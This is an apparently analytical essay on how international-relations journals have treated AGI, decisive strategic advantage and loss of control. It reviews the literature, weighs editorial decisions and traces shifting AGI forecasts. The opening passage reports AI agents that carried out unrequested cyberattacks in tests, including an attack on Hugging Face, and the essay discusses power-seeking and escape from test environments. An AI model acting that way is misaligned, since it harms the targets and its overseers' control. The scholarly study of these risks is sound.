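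Such a paper would meet some of the usual demands for case evidence, but its author would have to avoid choosing cases by their outcome. Companies disclose tests that go wrong but have less reason to describe the thousands in which agents stayed within their limits. The UK institute has published some figures that include both. The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested before release with its cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. Simulations show what a model may do, but not how a company or government would respond. Companies also hold most of the records, so a referee could seldom check an author's account against them.

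No AI system took power and kept it in any of the incidents. An author who used July's attack to argue for a risk of human extinction would still have to rely on the disputed arguments from computer science and philosophy, so a referee could accept every fact about the attack and still reject the conclusion.

IR scholars can more easily study how governments react to these incidents. Gunitsky reports that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping their test environments. An IR scholar could ask whether Beijing treats an attack by an American company's AI agents as an accident or as an act of the United States. Even a reviewer who rejects the danger of AI takeover, as the IR scholars Toni Erskine and Steven Miller do, could assess a paper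 on that question.

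## What refereed IR journals have accepted since 2023

Since 2023, refereed journals have published many articles on AI and war but few on AGI. Rendall and colleagues say that IR scholars study mainly narrow AI. They give no count, but their notes are consistent with the claim. They cite more than twenty journal articles from 2023 or later, many of them from philosophy journals. Only two are from IR journals: a 2024 piece by Kenneth Payne and Matthew Rendall's own article on the history of nuclear weapons.

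Those notes leave out several of the publications discussed below. But anyone writing about superintelligence for IR readers has good reason to cite what IR journals have published on it, so the three authors would probably have noticed a large literature.

### The record by journal

A search of *International Security* found no refereed articles on AGI, though it could have missed any that used another term, such as "transformative AI". Nobody appears to have published a similar search of *International Organization*, *Security Studies*, *International Affairs*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* or *Contemporary Security Policy*, so any of them may have carried an article on AGI. The table lists relevant publications in other journals and is certainly incomplete.

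| Journal | Publication | Subject | Is AGI the main subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Studies Review* | Forum, June 2024 | AI in war, international norms and strategy | No |
| *Review of International Studies* | Article, 2024 | Moral agency of people, institutions and machines | No |
| *European Journal of International Relations* | Article, 2026 | Lessons from the history of nuclear weapons | No |
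| *British Journal of Politics and International Relations* | Essay | General-purpose AI and what states know about one another | No |
| *Australian Journal of International Affairs* | Special issue, 2024 | AI in decisions to go to war | No |
| *Texas National Security Review* | Article, 2023 | Military automation | No |
| *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* | Special issue, January 2026 | Existing AI in decisions to go to war | No |
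| *Journal of Cyber Policy* | Article, December 2025 | AGI as an illusion | Yes |
| *AI & Society* | Several articles, 2025 and 2026 | Governing advanced AI, conflict between people and AI | Yes |

Rendall's article in the *European Journal of International Relations* deals with macrosecuritisation failure, the subject of Nathan Sears's doctoral research. Rendall and colleagues cite the article for the point that states behave as if nuclear deterrence will last for ever because no nuclear war has happened yet. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). They fear that early success in aligning AGI could make governments complacent in the same way. So a well-regarded IR journal will publish work on a threat to the whole species, at least when the threat, like nuclear war, has an eighty-year history.

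*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (*Texas National Security Review*) quotes ChatGPT's list of the military uses of AI and treats it as reflecting "a large speculative literature". A chatbot trained on that literature could repeat its main points on request, which suggests that they had become standard by 2023.

### AGI as a strategic problem

Ben Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2026, is the clearest example of an article that treats AGI itself as a military problem. Zweibelson expects AI to exceed people in cognitive ability, scale and scope within a decade, and thinks it will disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally. He illustrates this with an imagined war between an American and a Chinese AGI. He proposes a new philosophy of war that he calls "techno-eschatology", though Lindsay had used "eschatology" to criticise people who believe in AGI.

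An IR referee would probably ask what evidence could count against this philosophy. If AGI overturns all strategic thought, no past war can be evidence about AGI. Weisiger, by contrast, assumed that the history of war would still apply, so readers could at least dispute his examples. Zweibelson's article is also weak evidence of what IR journals accept, because it appeared in an online journal of the Marine Corps University Press and it is not clear whether outside referees judged it.

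Refereed articles that apply IR theory to advanced AI have appeared in *AI & Society*, including Goldstein's on bargaining between people and AI. In 2025 the journal published "International governance of advancing artificial intelligence" by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager. Rendall and colleagues cite it on whether anyone could verify an agreement to restrict superintelligence, and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. IR scholars have asked both questions about nuclear weapons for decades, so the article's subject would have suited an IR journal. Jordan and Trager, who are political scientists, don't seem to have said whether they submitted it to one. In the same year, Perry World House and RAND commissioned the papers in Kreps and colleagues' volume on the AGI race.

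### AGI as an illusion

The *Journal of Cyber Policy* article is *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) by Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project (not the RAND researcher Karl Mueller). In the subtitle, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He argues that much of the urgency about regulating AI comes from the fear that AGI will cause human extinction, and that this fear rests on several linked fallacies.

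One of these is the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's. Another is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to machines. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which announced an earlier version, says Mueller reached these conclusions by examining work in computer science, economics and philosophy.

The objection to general intelligence may count against the term "AGI" more than against the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Even if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a system with enough of them to do AI research, design weapons and plan military operations could give its owner a large advantage. The charge of anthropomorphism is stronger against writers who assume that a machine would want to live than against Rendall and colleagues, whose argument about power-seeking doesn't require a conscious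 machine. To refute them, Mueller would have to show that training can't produce a system that seeks power to reach its goals.

Mueller prefers rules for particular uses of AI. In a summary for Georgia Tech, Tess Malone gives the examples of doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling AI and copyright. They know their fields, and their rules could deal with harms that are already happening. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, before any doctor or lawyer was using them. Preventing such an attack requires rules for developers, which someone could support without believing in AGI.

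Mueller had already made nearly the same case in *The Myth of AGI*, a paper that the Internet Governance Project announced in May 2024, about nineteen months before the journal article. The delay did the argument little harm, because the claim that AGI makes no sense as a concept doesn't depend on the latest model. A paper predicting AGI by 2027 would have lost much of its value in that time. Mueller could also study how belief in AGI affects policy from existing laws and speeches, so he didn't need evidence about AGI itself.

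### General-purpose AI and the mind of the enemy

Other papers discuss systems that no longer fit the description of narrow AI, without making AGI their subject. *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's introduction to the 2024 forum in *International Studies Review*, opens with a survey of 480 AI researchers, more than a third of whom found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. It then covers war, international law and norms, and strategy, but has no separate heading for loss of control.

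On strategy, the two editors discuss the fear that the first state to use AI well might gain a "decisive advantage in decision-making". This is much less than a decisive strategic advantage, since a government may make better decisions than its rivals without being able to rule them. They also report Horowitz's reply that commercial AI spreads too quickly for one state to gain such an advantage. The editors themselves think AI seems to widen existing inequalities of power more than it upsets them.

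In another contribution to the forum, Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen explain why some scholars distrust bold claims about AI. They recall that early IR work on cyber conflict reasoned from the features of the technology without evidence of its use, and that writers warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". They see the same habit in work on AI and recommend studying how organisations adopt AI. A referee who remembered those warnings might be wary of a paper on decisive advantage, though a mistaken forecast about cyberattacks is only weak evidence about AGI.

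Payne's contribution compares human and machine decisions. People evolved in groups that fought one another, so they constantly try to work out what others intend, using what psychologists call theory of mind. A machine-learning system adjusts itself to increase a measurable reward, and empathy is hard to express as one. Payne had therefore argued in earlier work that AI would be good at tactics, such as manoeuvre and accurate fire, but poor at strategy.

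Payne now found a flaw in the division between tactical and strategic decisions, because some tactical decisions also depend on social meaning. A soldier who sees a child reach for a gun must judge whether the child means to surrender it or fire it. Payne concluded that the important difference is whether a decision, tactical or strategic, depends on such judgements.

He writes that he would have stopped there a year earlier. Because of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, he came to think that machines might soon have some sort of theory of mind. If machines can infer what an enemy intends, it is harder to defend the division of labour in Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2022 article, in which machines predict and people judge.

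Payne had written about AGI directly in a 2018 book. According to a review published by Air University Press, he gave three reasons to expect AGI to behave in unfamiliar ways: it would lack the survival instinct that evolution gave people, it would not need to behave socially as they do, and it would look for perfect solutions where people settle for adequate ones. He also considered humans merging with AGI. In a book, he had room to add such speculation to an argument about human evolution and war.

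Sticher's *War and peace in the age of AI* begins with the shift from narrow applications to more capable general-purpose models. She thinks the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a subtler transformation. Despite current concern about disinformation, she expects AI to give leaders better information about what their adversaries intend and do. Since uncertainty shapes how states deal with one another, this would change international politics even if no state gained a large lead.

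In the bargaining model of war, better information can prevent a war. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to have a 70 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of winning. They are disputing a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong rival will accept 0.6 and a weak one 0.2. If the government offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the rival is weak and can expect 0.2 from a war when the rival is strong, which averages 0.5. It therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 50 per cent chance of war. If it could use AI to learn how strong the rival was, it could make an offer the rival would accept and avoid war.

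Baele's own contribution to the forum gives reason to doubt that information will improve. AI can also produce false satellite images that make one state misjudge another's forces. In one simulation, a fictional non-state group used faked evidence to bring the United States and China to the brink of war. Baele grants that such forecasts still rest on hypothetical scenarios. Sticher could be right about governments with good intelligence services and plenty of time, while the danger Baele describes is greatest in a crisis, when officials have no time to check an image. Neither argument depends on AGI, although AGI would presumably be better at both detecting and making fakes.

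### Erskine and Miller on the decision to go to war

In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) give the fullest explanation of why IR scholars might leave AGI aside. Toni Erskine is a professor of international politics at the Australian National University. Steven Miller directs a security programme at Harvard and, according to the article's author note, is editor-in-chief of *International Security*. His published opinion is rare evidence of what an editor of a core journal thinks about AGI, though it doesn't show how he handles manuscripts.

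Erskine and Miller's article introduces thirteen others on how AI may affect decisions to start a war. They limit the subject to existing technologies, which they think could affect such decisions in two ways. An automated defence might start a war, for instance if underwater drones from two countries fired on each other. Or leaders might believe a program's warning that a neighbour was about to attack.

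Erskine and Miller call this development imminent and inevitable. Courts, hospitals and airlines already use AI to support decisions. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, and companies want to sell them AI. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply AI to American defence or intelligence agencies through partner firms. Erskine and Miller note that these companies benefit commercially when officials believe they are in a race with China. OpenAI, for example, invoked national security when it lobbied for the right to train its models on copyrighted work.

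They discuss AGI only briefly and call claims that it has arrived or is about to arrive "unfounded". They accept that language models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge holding written conversations can't reliably tell a machine from a person, but they regard this as imitation. In their view, a language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next without understanding what it writes or caring whether it is true, and it is working as designed even when it produces a falsehood.

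They see the danger in "simulated capacities that may entice those in power to cede responsibility" rather than in AI that escapes human control. People already tend to trust what computers tell them. A president who thinks a program has weighed the evidence and the ethics may follow its advice too readily and blame it if a war goes badly. They also think fear of a future AGI distracts from this risk.

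The argument about imitation doesn't settle whether AGI is near. Rendall and colleagues use a definition of AGI based on how well a system performs cognitive tasks, and a chess program beats grandmasters without understanding chess as they do. Erskine and Miller discuss neither forecasts nor measurements of what AI systems can do, which would bear more directly on the question. Their warning about leaders still applies, because a leader may defer to a weak system that sounds human or to a strong one that is usually right. The temptation to defer would therefore probably grow with AGI.

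Erskine and Miller do accept that current AI poses one existential danger, through its use with nuclear weapons. Governments have largely agreed that a person must decide whether to launch them, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this in November 2024. But a president may merely approve a recommendation that nobody in the room can check. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and if each used its own system, the president might receive conflicting advice in a crisis.

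They also briefly discuss decisive advantage. AI could help a state find mobile missiles or submarines, but they think it is unlikely in the foreseeable future to make nuclear forces so vulnerable that an enemy would be tempted to destroy them all. They worry more that leaders will be unsure whether their own weapons would survive and so use them early. Fearon reached a similar conclusion about AGI, at much greater length.

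International rules have mostly ignored the use of AI in decisions to start a war. The political declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 deals with weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that advises a cabinet. A document from a Seoul summit in September 2024, which 61 states supported, goes a little further by mentioning miscalculation and escalation.

The other articles in the issue study specific questions within this narrower subject. Ashley Deeks asks when a state is legally responsible if its system starts a war by mistake, and imagines an underwater vehicle that can't recognise a warning shot. Paul Lushenko ran an experiment on what makes American military officers trust AI in strategic decisions. He can question officers about a machine's advice today, but they would have to imagine AGI. Karina Vold, more hopeful than most, argues that AI could help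 tired or emotional commanders reason better.

Erskine and Miller concede that their forecast "remains speculative", because no government is known to have gone to war on the advice of AI. They suggest that regulators may overlook the danger because they fail to imagine it, a complaint that writers on superintelligence also make about their critics. Unlike those writers, Erskine and Miller speculate about how leaders will use technology that already exists, and they can support their forecast with its effects in medicine, aviation and the courts.

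### Which claims have entered

IR journals have accepted the claim that AI may change war and diplomacy, but usually in a cautious form and about existing or near-term systems. They have also accepted parts of the claim that AI could give one state a decisive advantage, such as the fear of a first mover or of vulnerable nuclear forces. No article in the IR journals listed above assumes AGI and examines whether it would let one state dominate the others. CNAS wrote in August 2026 that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China had received "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the technology's development. CNAS had a reason to emphasise this gap, because it was introducing a report meant to fill it.

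Loss of control is the argument that refereed IR journals have accepted least. Erskine and Miller mention it only to say what they are not studying, and its defenders publish mainly in philosophy journals and *AI & Society*. Length may be part of the reason. Erskine and Miller set AGI aside in a few sentences, but Rendall and colleagues spend several pages explaining the alignment problem before discussing how a race would affect it. In a journal with a strict word limit, those pages would leave less room for the politics.

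The preprint by Rendall and colleagues would go further than anything in the table if an IR journal published it, because it covers decisive advantage, preventive war and loss of control together. The posted version doesn't mention a journal, and no journal appears to have announced accepting it. The preprint appeared only in October 2026, so the lack of an announcement doesn't suggest that a journal has rejected it.

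## Did the selection filter out hype or leave a blind spot?

IR journals have published very little about what AGI would do to world politics if it were developed. Editors were right to leave out arguments about AGI if most are hype, but if some are sound, scholars neglected a subject that presidents now discuss. Magazines may have been the right place for such arguments, or editors may have had hardly any papers to reject.

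### Lindsay's case for the filter

Lindsay's essay contains the best reasons for an editor to turn such papers down, though it doesn't mention journals. He complains that writers on AGI mean very different things by the term. Suppose a critic shows that AI can't plan a military campaign. An author can answer that AGI only means AI that does most office work, then go back to superintelligence when explaining why the subject is urgent.

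Lindsay also finds contradictions in the security chapter of Henry Kissinger's last book, whose co-authors include Eric Schmidt. In that chapter, AI will both determine the order of the world and destabilise it, and leaders can't trust their best intelligence, yet machines kill with little uncertainty. Lindsay invokes the principle of explosion, a rule of logic under which a contradiction implies anything. If AI brings order, then the statement "AI brings order or pigs can fly" is true. If AI also doesn't bring order, that statement can be true only if pigs can fly.

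The passages Lindsay quotes are vague, but they don't strictly contradict each other. Nuclear weapons shaped the Cold War order and could also have destroyed it. A general may have very accurate missiles and still distrust a spy's report. A referee could ask for clearer wording without rejecting the whole argument. Disagreement between authors is also different from contradiction within one argument. Lindsay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone and wants a worldwide halt to large training runs, and describes the investor Peter Thiel, who warns that fear of such threats will lead to global tyranny. Each could defend his view consistently, and an editor judges only one manuscript at a time.

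Lindsay's most practical warning is about the financial interests behind claims about AGI. He quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. AI companies need investors to believe in AGI, and the safety rules they advocate would make it harder for new firms to compete. Weapons makers and the officials who buy from them can point to the danger of China winning the race. These interests give editors good reason to check a company's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. Medical journals publish trials funded by drug companies, as long as the researchers disclose the funding and describe their methods. A professor who asks what rivals would do if AGI existed may have no financial interest in the answer.

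Lindsay does want people to study military AI. His list of neglected problems includes leaders who stumble into long wars because they expect too much of AI, and officers who depend on it so heavily that they read and write badly. Erskine and Miller's special issue covers leaders who may trust existing systems too much, which is close to what he recommends. By his standard, editors have chosen fairly well.

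### Gunitsky's case for a blind spot

Gunitsky thinks his colleagues are right to doubt what AI executives say, but he also thinks the subject deserves study even if the odds of disaster are tiny. The same argument applies to asteroids, which could also kill everyone, and a journal has room for only a few dozen articles a year. IR scholars therefore need a further reason to choose AGI over other remote dangers. One such reason is that rivalry between governments could make the danger worse, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

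Gunitsky also argues that fear of AI already affects politics, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence. Vice-President JD Vance, for instance, referred to the forecast scenario *AI 2027* in May 2025 when he discussed the AI race with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. False beliefs can matter a great deal. In the late 1950s, many American politicians thought the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles. The United States was ahead, but the belief helped win support for building more missiles.

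A scholar could study the fear of AGI in the same way and remain as sceptical as Lindsay. The evidence would be speeches, budgets and interviews with officials, so referees could apply their usual standards. Milton Mueller's article on AGI as an illusion comes close, but it appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The lack of such work in the core journals is therefore harder to defend than the lack of work on superintelligence itself. But much of the political interest dates from 2025 and 2026, so some articles may still be under review.

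Citations of Nathan Sears's work suggest some demand for research on threats to the human species. Gunitsky, who served on Sears's doctoral committee, notes that Sears has more citations than many tenured professors, although he died before he could start an academic career. Sears wrote about nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, so his citation count doesn't show how many readers were interested in AI.

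### Testing in journals and exploring in magazines

A defender of the journals could say that scholars divided the work sensibly between magazines and journals. Possible futures are easy to describe but take referees time to check, and editors already struggle to find referees. Readers of *Foreign Affairs* know that an essay is its author's opinion, whereas officials may treat a refereed article as established knowledge. On this view, magazines should try out ideas about AGI, and journals should take up the ones that somebody can test. Readers could still find the arguments in magazines in the meantime.

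Henry Farrell, a political scientist who writes the newsletter Programmable Mutter, argues in *International relations has a problem with the future* (2026) that scholars should instead produce many accounts of the future, including incompatible ones, so that governments can prepare for more than one. He thinks that world politics may be in the early stages of a large change. Such changes involve positive feedback, in which a development feeds on itself, and it is very hard to predict where they will lead. He therefore calls testing one possible future against another "a hopeless endeavor" and would have scholars check only that each account is not obviously wrong or self-contradictory.

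Farrell expects his proposal to annoy nearly everyone in the discipline. He was writing about the second Trump administration and the international order, but an intelligence explosion would also be a case of positive feedback, so his reasoning applies to AGI if such an explosion is possible. Under his minimum test, a referee could still reject a paper for the contradictions that Lindsay describes, but not for its lack of historical cases. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt had already blamed "simplistic hypothesis testing" for the neglect of theory in a 2013 article, which was one of the readings in Drezner's seminar.

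Farrell's proposal risks letting a minister who receives twenty incompatible futures pick the one that supports what the ministry already wanted to do. The division of labour between magazines and journals works only if someone takes the magazines' ideas back to the journals. Fearon and Weisiger examined the claim of decisive advantage, but in papers for policy institutes. If their arguments stay there, much of the testing of these ideas will also have happened outside the journals.

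### Whether there was anything to reject

IR journals may have published little about AGI and superintelligence because few scholars wrote papers on the subject, rather than because editors rejected them. E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (2022) reports that discussion of risks to humanity's survival took place mostly in philosophy. It describes scholars of such risks and scholars of IR as "fundamentally disjointed" communities. The article appeared about two months before ChatGPT, so it describes the discipline before the recent interest in AI.

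It names only one notable exception, a project by Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad on a possible war between the United States and China. It does not mention the articles Sears published in 2020 and 2021. A writer looking for IR research on existential risk overlooked some of the best of it, which suggests that the two communities knew little of each other. The omission also shows that such impressions can leave out existing papers, including unpublished ones.

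If few IR scholars wrote about AGI, then editors didn't keep it out of the journals, but that doesn't show that the discipline chose its subjects well. Scholars decide what to write about partly from what they see published. A doctoral student who has never read an article on AGI in *International Organization* may conclude that the subject is not part of the field, even if no editor has ever rejected a paper on it.

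### When an editor should take the risk

An editor usually can't be sure whether a paper is sound. Let *p* be the chance that it is, *B* the benefit of printing it if it is sound and *C* the cost of printing it if it is unsound. On average, printing the paper gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 4 and *C* is 1, the editor should accept any paper with more than a 20 per cent chance of being sound. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if the two values are swapped.

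A paper on AGI can be sound without showing that AGI is coming. For example, it might argue that if one country were about to build AGI, its rivals would have a reason to attack early. That argument could be correct even if no one ever builds AGI, so a referee who agrees with Lindsay about the odds of AGI could still think the paper 60 per cent likely to be sound.

The odds of AGI affect *B*, because the paper is more useful if AGI arrives. Suppose a sound paper is worth 1 for its contribution to theory and another 60 if AGI arrives while the paper can still help someone. An editor who puts the chance of that at 5 per cent values the paper at 4 (1 + 0.05 × 60), which gives the threshold of 20 per cent. If the editor puts the chance at zero, the paper is worth 1 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the threshold is still about 49 per cent. Gunitsky's point about minuscule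 odds therefore changes the decision only if the consequences are worth far more than 60. They may be, since he has human extinction in mind, but a sceptical editor could make the same argument about many unlikely disasters.

The case for printing a paper on AGI is weaker at a journal with few pages than at one that publishes online without a limit, because the paper takes the place of another. If it replaces an ordinary paper worth 1, with *B* at 4 and *C* at 1, it needs more than a 40 per cent chance of being sound to be the better choice.

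Editors may also weigh mistakes differently than their readers do. Colleagues will remember a foolish article about superintelligence and who printed it, but hardly anyone will hear of a good one that an editor turned down. An editor who counts this embarrassment might act as if *C* were 4 instead of 1, which raises the threshold from 20 to 50 per cent with *B* still at 4. That editor would reject any paper that falls between the two thresholds, even though printing it would be worthwhile for the discipline.

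### Ten journals with one standard

A mistaken rejection does little harm if another journal takes the paper. Suppose a sound paper has a 90 per cent chance of rejection at each of ten journals, roughly the rate for ordinary papers at a leading journal. If the journals' decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If their editors and referees all judge alike, the chance is 90 per cent, because a paper rejected by one journal would be rejected by all of them.

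Shared standards also keep out unsound papers. Suppose each journal has a 98 per cent chance of rejecting such a paper. The table compares the two extremes.

| | Journals judge alike | Journals judge independently |
|---|---|---|
| Sound paper accepted somewhere | 10% | 65% |
| Unsound paper accepted somewhere | 2% | 18% |
| Share of published papers that are sound, if authors submit equal numbers of each | 83% | 78% |

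With independent journals, readers would get more than six times as many sound papers, and the papers they read would be only slightly less reliable. If unsound papers outnumbered sound ones by ten to one, the sound share would be 33 per cent with shared standards and 26 per cent without. Lindsay, who thinks most writing on AGI is worthless, would probably consider that ratio realistic. Even then, independent journals would give readers many more sound papers, but readers would have to find them among more unsound ones.

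Real journals fall somewhere between these extremes. Many IR scholars learned their methods from the same textbooks and referee for several journals, so their judgments probably agree more often than they would by chance. But the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published an article in 2016 that discussed general AI, and *AI & Society* has published several on superintelligence. An author aiming for the core journals also has to submit to them one at a time. At three months each, ten rejections would take two and a half years, by which time a paper about AI would need rewriting.

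An author writing about AGI could benefit more from one editor with a different standard than from nine more editors with the usual one. For instance, a core journal could announce a special issue on AGI and choose referees from both IR and computer science.

### Climate change

IR journals neglected climate change although scholars agreed that it mattered. TRIP classified 5,306 articles published in twelve leading IR journals between 1980 and 2012, and only 124 of them, or 2.3 per cent, dealt substantially with the environment. Sending, Øverland and Hornburg (2020), as quoted by E-International Relations, found that 0.77 per cent of articles in five top IR journals from 2015 to 2019 were about climate change.

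During that second period, in February 2016, TRIP asked IR scholars in the United States to name the three most important policy issues facing the country. Fifty-one per cent chose climate change, almost as many as chose conflict in the Middle East. So a subject can be nearly absent from the journals even when about half of the IR scholars surveyed consider it one of the country's most important policy issues.

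Lack of evidence does not explain the absence well. Climate scholars have temperature records, decades of negotiations, and treaties that some states joined and others left. By the textbooks' standards, climate change is much easier to study than AGI.

A shortage of specialists explains part of it. In TRIP's 2014 survey, 7 per cent of IR scholars gave the environment as their main (3.2 per cent) or secondary (3.8 per cent) area of research, compared with 2.3 per cent of articles. The comparison is rough, because the articles go back to 1980 and specialists may have preferred their own journals, such as *Global Environmental Politics*. Graduate teaching probably kept the number of specialists down. Jeff Colgan (2016) studied reading lists from introductory IR courses at 42 universities and estimated that less than 1 per cent of the readings were about environmental politics.

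Teaching and habit could have kept AGI out of the journals in the same way, even if few referees were hostile. The comparison supports both Gunitsky and those who say editors had little to reject. It doesn't show that AGI matters as much as climate change, which had scientific consensus behind it long before 2016.

### The revolution in military affairs

Scholars' doubts about a "revolution in military affairs" proved better founded. In the 1990s its advocates expected sensors, computers and guided weapons to transform war. The Gulf War of 1991 impressed them because some 795,000 coalition troops had defeated Iraq and only about 240 of them were killed. In a 1996 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Joseph Nye and Admiral William Owens argued that the country best able to lead the information revolution would be more powerful than any other.

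Later that year *International Security* published an article in which Stephen Biddle questioned whether technology alone explained the result. He simulated one tank battle on a computer under different conditions. When the simulated Iraqis avoided mistakes the real ones had made, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans had the same equipment. Biddle concluded that the technology had been so effective because the enemy was so unskilled.

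The advocates were right about the weapons. Less than a tenth of the munitions American forces used against Iraq in 1991 were guided, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion, which reached Baghdad in three weeks. But about 4,500 American service members died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, most of them during the occupation. Better weapons had made it easier to defeat an army, but not much easier to control a country. Lindsay draws a similar lesson from cyberwar, where he thinks people exaggerated the danger of catastrophic attacks compared with everyday espionage.

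Here the division of labour worked as its defenders say it should. A magazine printed a bold claim, and within the same year a core journal printed a test of a closely related one. Biddle could start from a real war, as scholars of AGI cannot, but his most important evidence came from hypothetical battles. The episode therefore supports publishing doubts about AGI at least as much as leaving the subject out.

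Both comparisons are biased, because climate change comes to mind for having mattered despite neglect, and the military revolution for having fallen short of predictions. A fairer test would list every subject that IR journals neglected in 1990 and count how many had become important by 2020. Nobody appears to have made such a list.

### Dated claims by November 2026

Some forecasts about AGI can soon be tested. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over coding and AI research in 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows. In one of its two endings, AI kills all but a few people by the middle of 2030 and, as Lindsay recounts, keeps the survivors rather like pets. The scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

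By January 2026 the group expected AI to take longer, and Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Its dates then began to move closer, and in April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave two main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They now thought the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also now estimated that AI would need to complete coding tasks equal to one year of work, rather than three, before it could replace programmers.

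In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any would be. They added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a forecast of 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

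| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding and AI research in 2027 |
| January 2026 | AI automates coding in the early 2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

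The rows are not fully comparable. Automated coding means a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is a higher standard. It means a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, and this group published its revisions in both directions. But a journal would have had trouble with a paper that depended on any of these dates. An author who submitted a paper in January 2026 using the new estimates would have seen the forecasters abandon them before many journals had reached a decision.

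The November change rests mainly on a METR report about Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, gaining about 29 points a year instead of 15. The margin of error for the 1.9 figure was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself might account for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

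The forecasters combine these two figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, they attribute 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 to AI, which means AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. According to Lifland and colleagues, that would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If the true rate were 1.1, the same calculation would give about 1.08. METR's public report also omits the detailed evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause, which a referee would most want to see.

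Lindsay's near-zero odds of AGI can't be scored yet either, since the earliest date he named is 2027. His definition requires a system to exceed people in every area. A system could replace every researcher at an AI company and still not meet it, for instance because it was worse than people at judging character. He and the forecasters could therefore both be right in 2027. He complains that believers change their definitions, but his own forecast is hard to prove wrong partly because his definition is so strict.

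The predictions that can already be checked don't fully support either side. Sceptical forecasters have underestimated what AI can do. For example, the superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was ten years too late. Lindsay's criticism that the curves behind *AI 2027* looked more precise than they were has held up better, since the group behind it moved its own forecast dates by several years and back in about nineteen months.

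### Capability and strategic effect

None of these forecasts measures how AI would affect a state's power. METR's score combines tests that mostly have clear aims and checkable answers. Lindsay argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war is different, because AI companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems and a legal order in which to do business, while armies fight rarely, often don't know what is happening and have no higher authority to appeal to. AI's success in commerce may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work in battle.

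His objection has less force against AI that improves AI, because software research offers plenty of data and quick tests. It has more force when a government tries to use the result against an enemy. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2035, and gives decisive strategic advantage a 10 per cent chance if it does. The chance of both is 1 per cent. If the reader raised the chance of AGI to 50 per cent after reading METR's report, the chance of both would rise to 5 per cent. A reader who agreed with Fearon might give decisive advantage only a 1 per cent chance, in which case the same change would raise the chance of both from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. Test scores can change the estimate for AGI, but changing the estimate for decisive advantage requires evidence about submarines, factories and how governments behave in a crisis, which IR scholars are better placed to judge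 than AI companies are.

Faster AI research is more directly relevant to loss of control. A company could lose control of an AI system that isn't able to win a war for a government, so doubts about battlefield data or hidden missiles are weaker arguments against this danger than against the claim of decisive advantage. But a more capable system poses this danger only if it would resist its owners, which METR's score does not measure.
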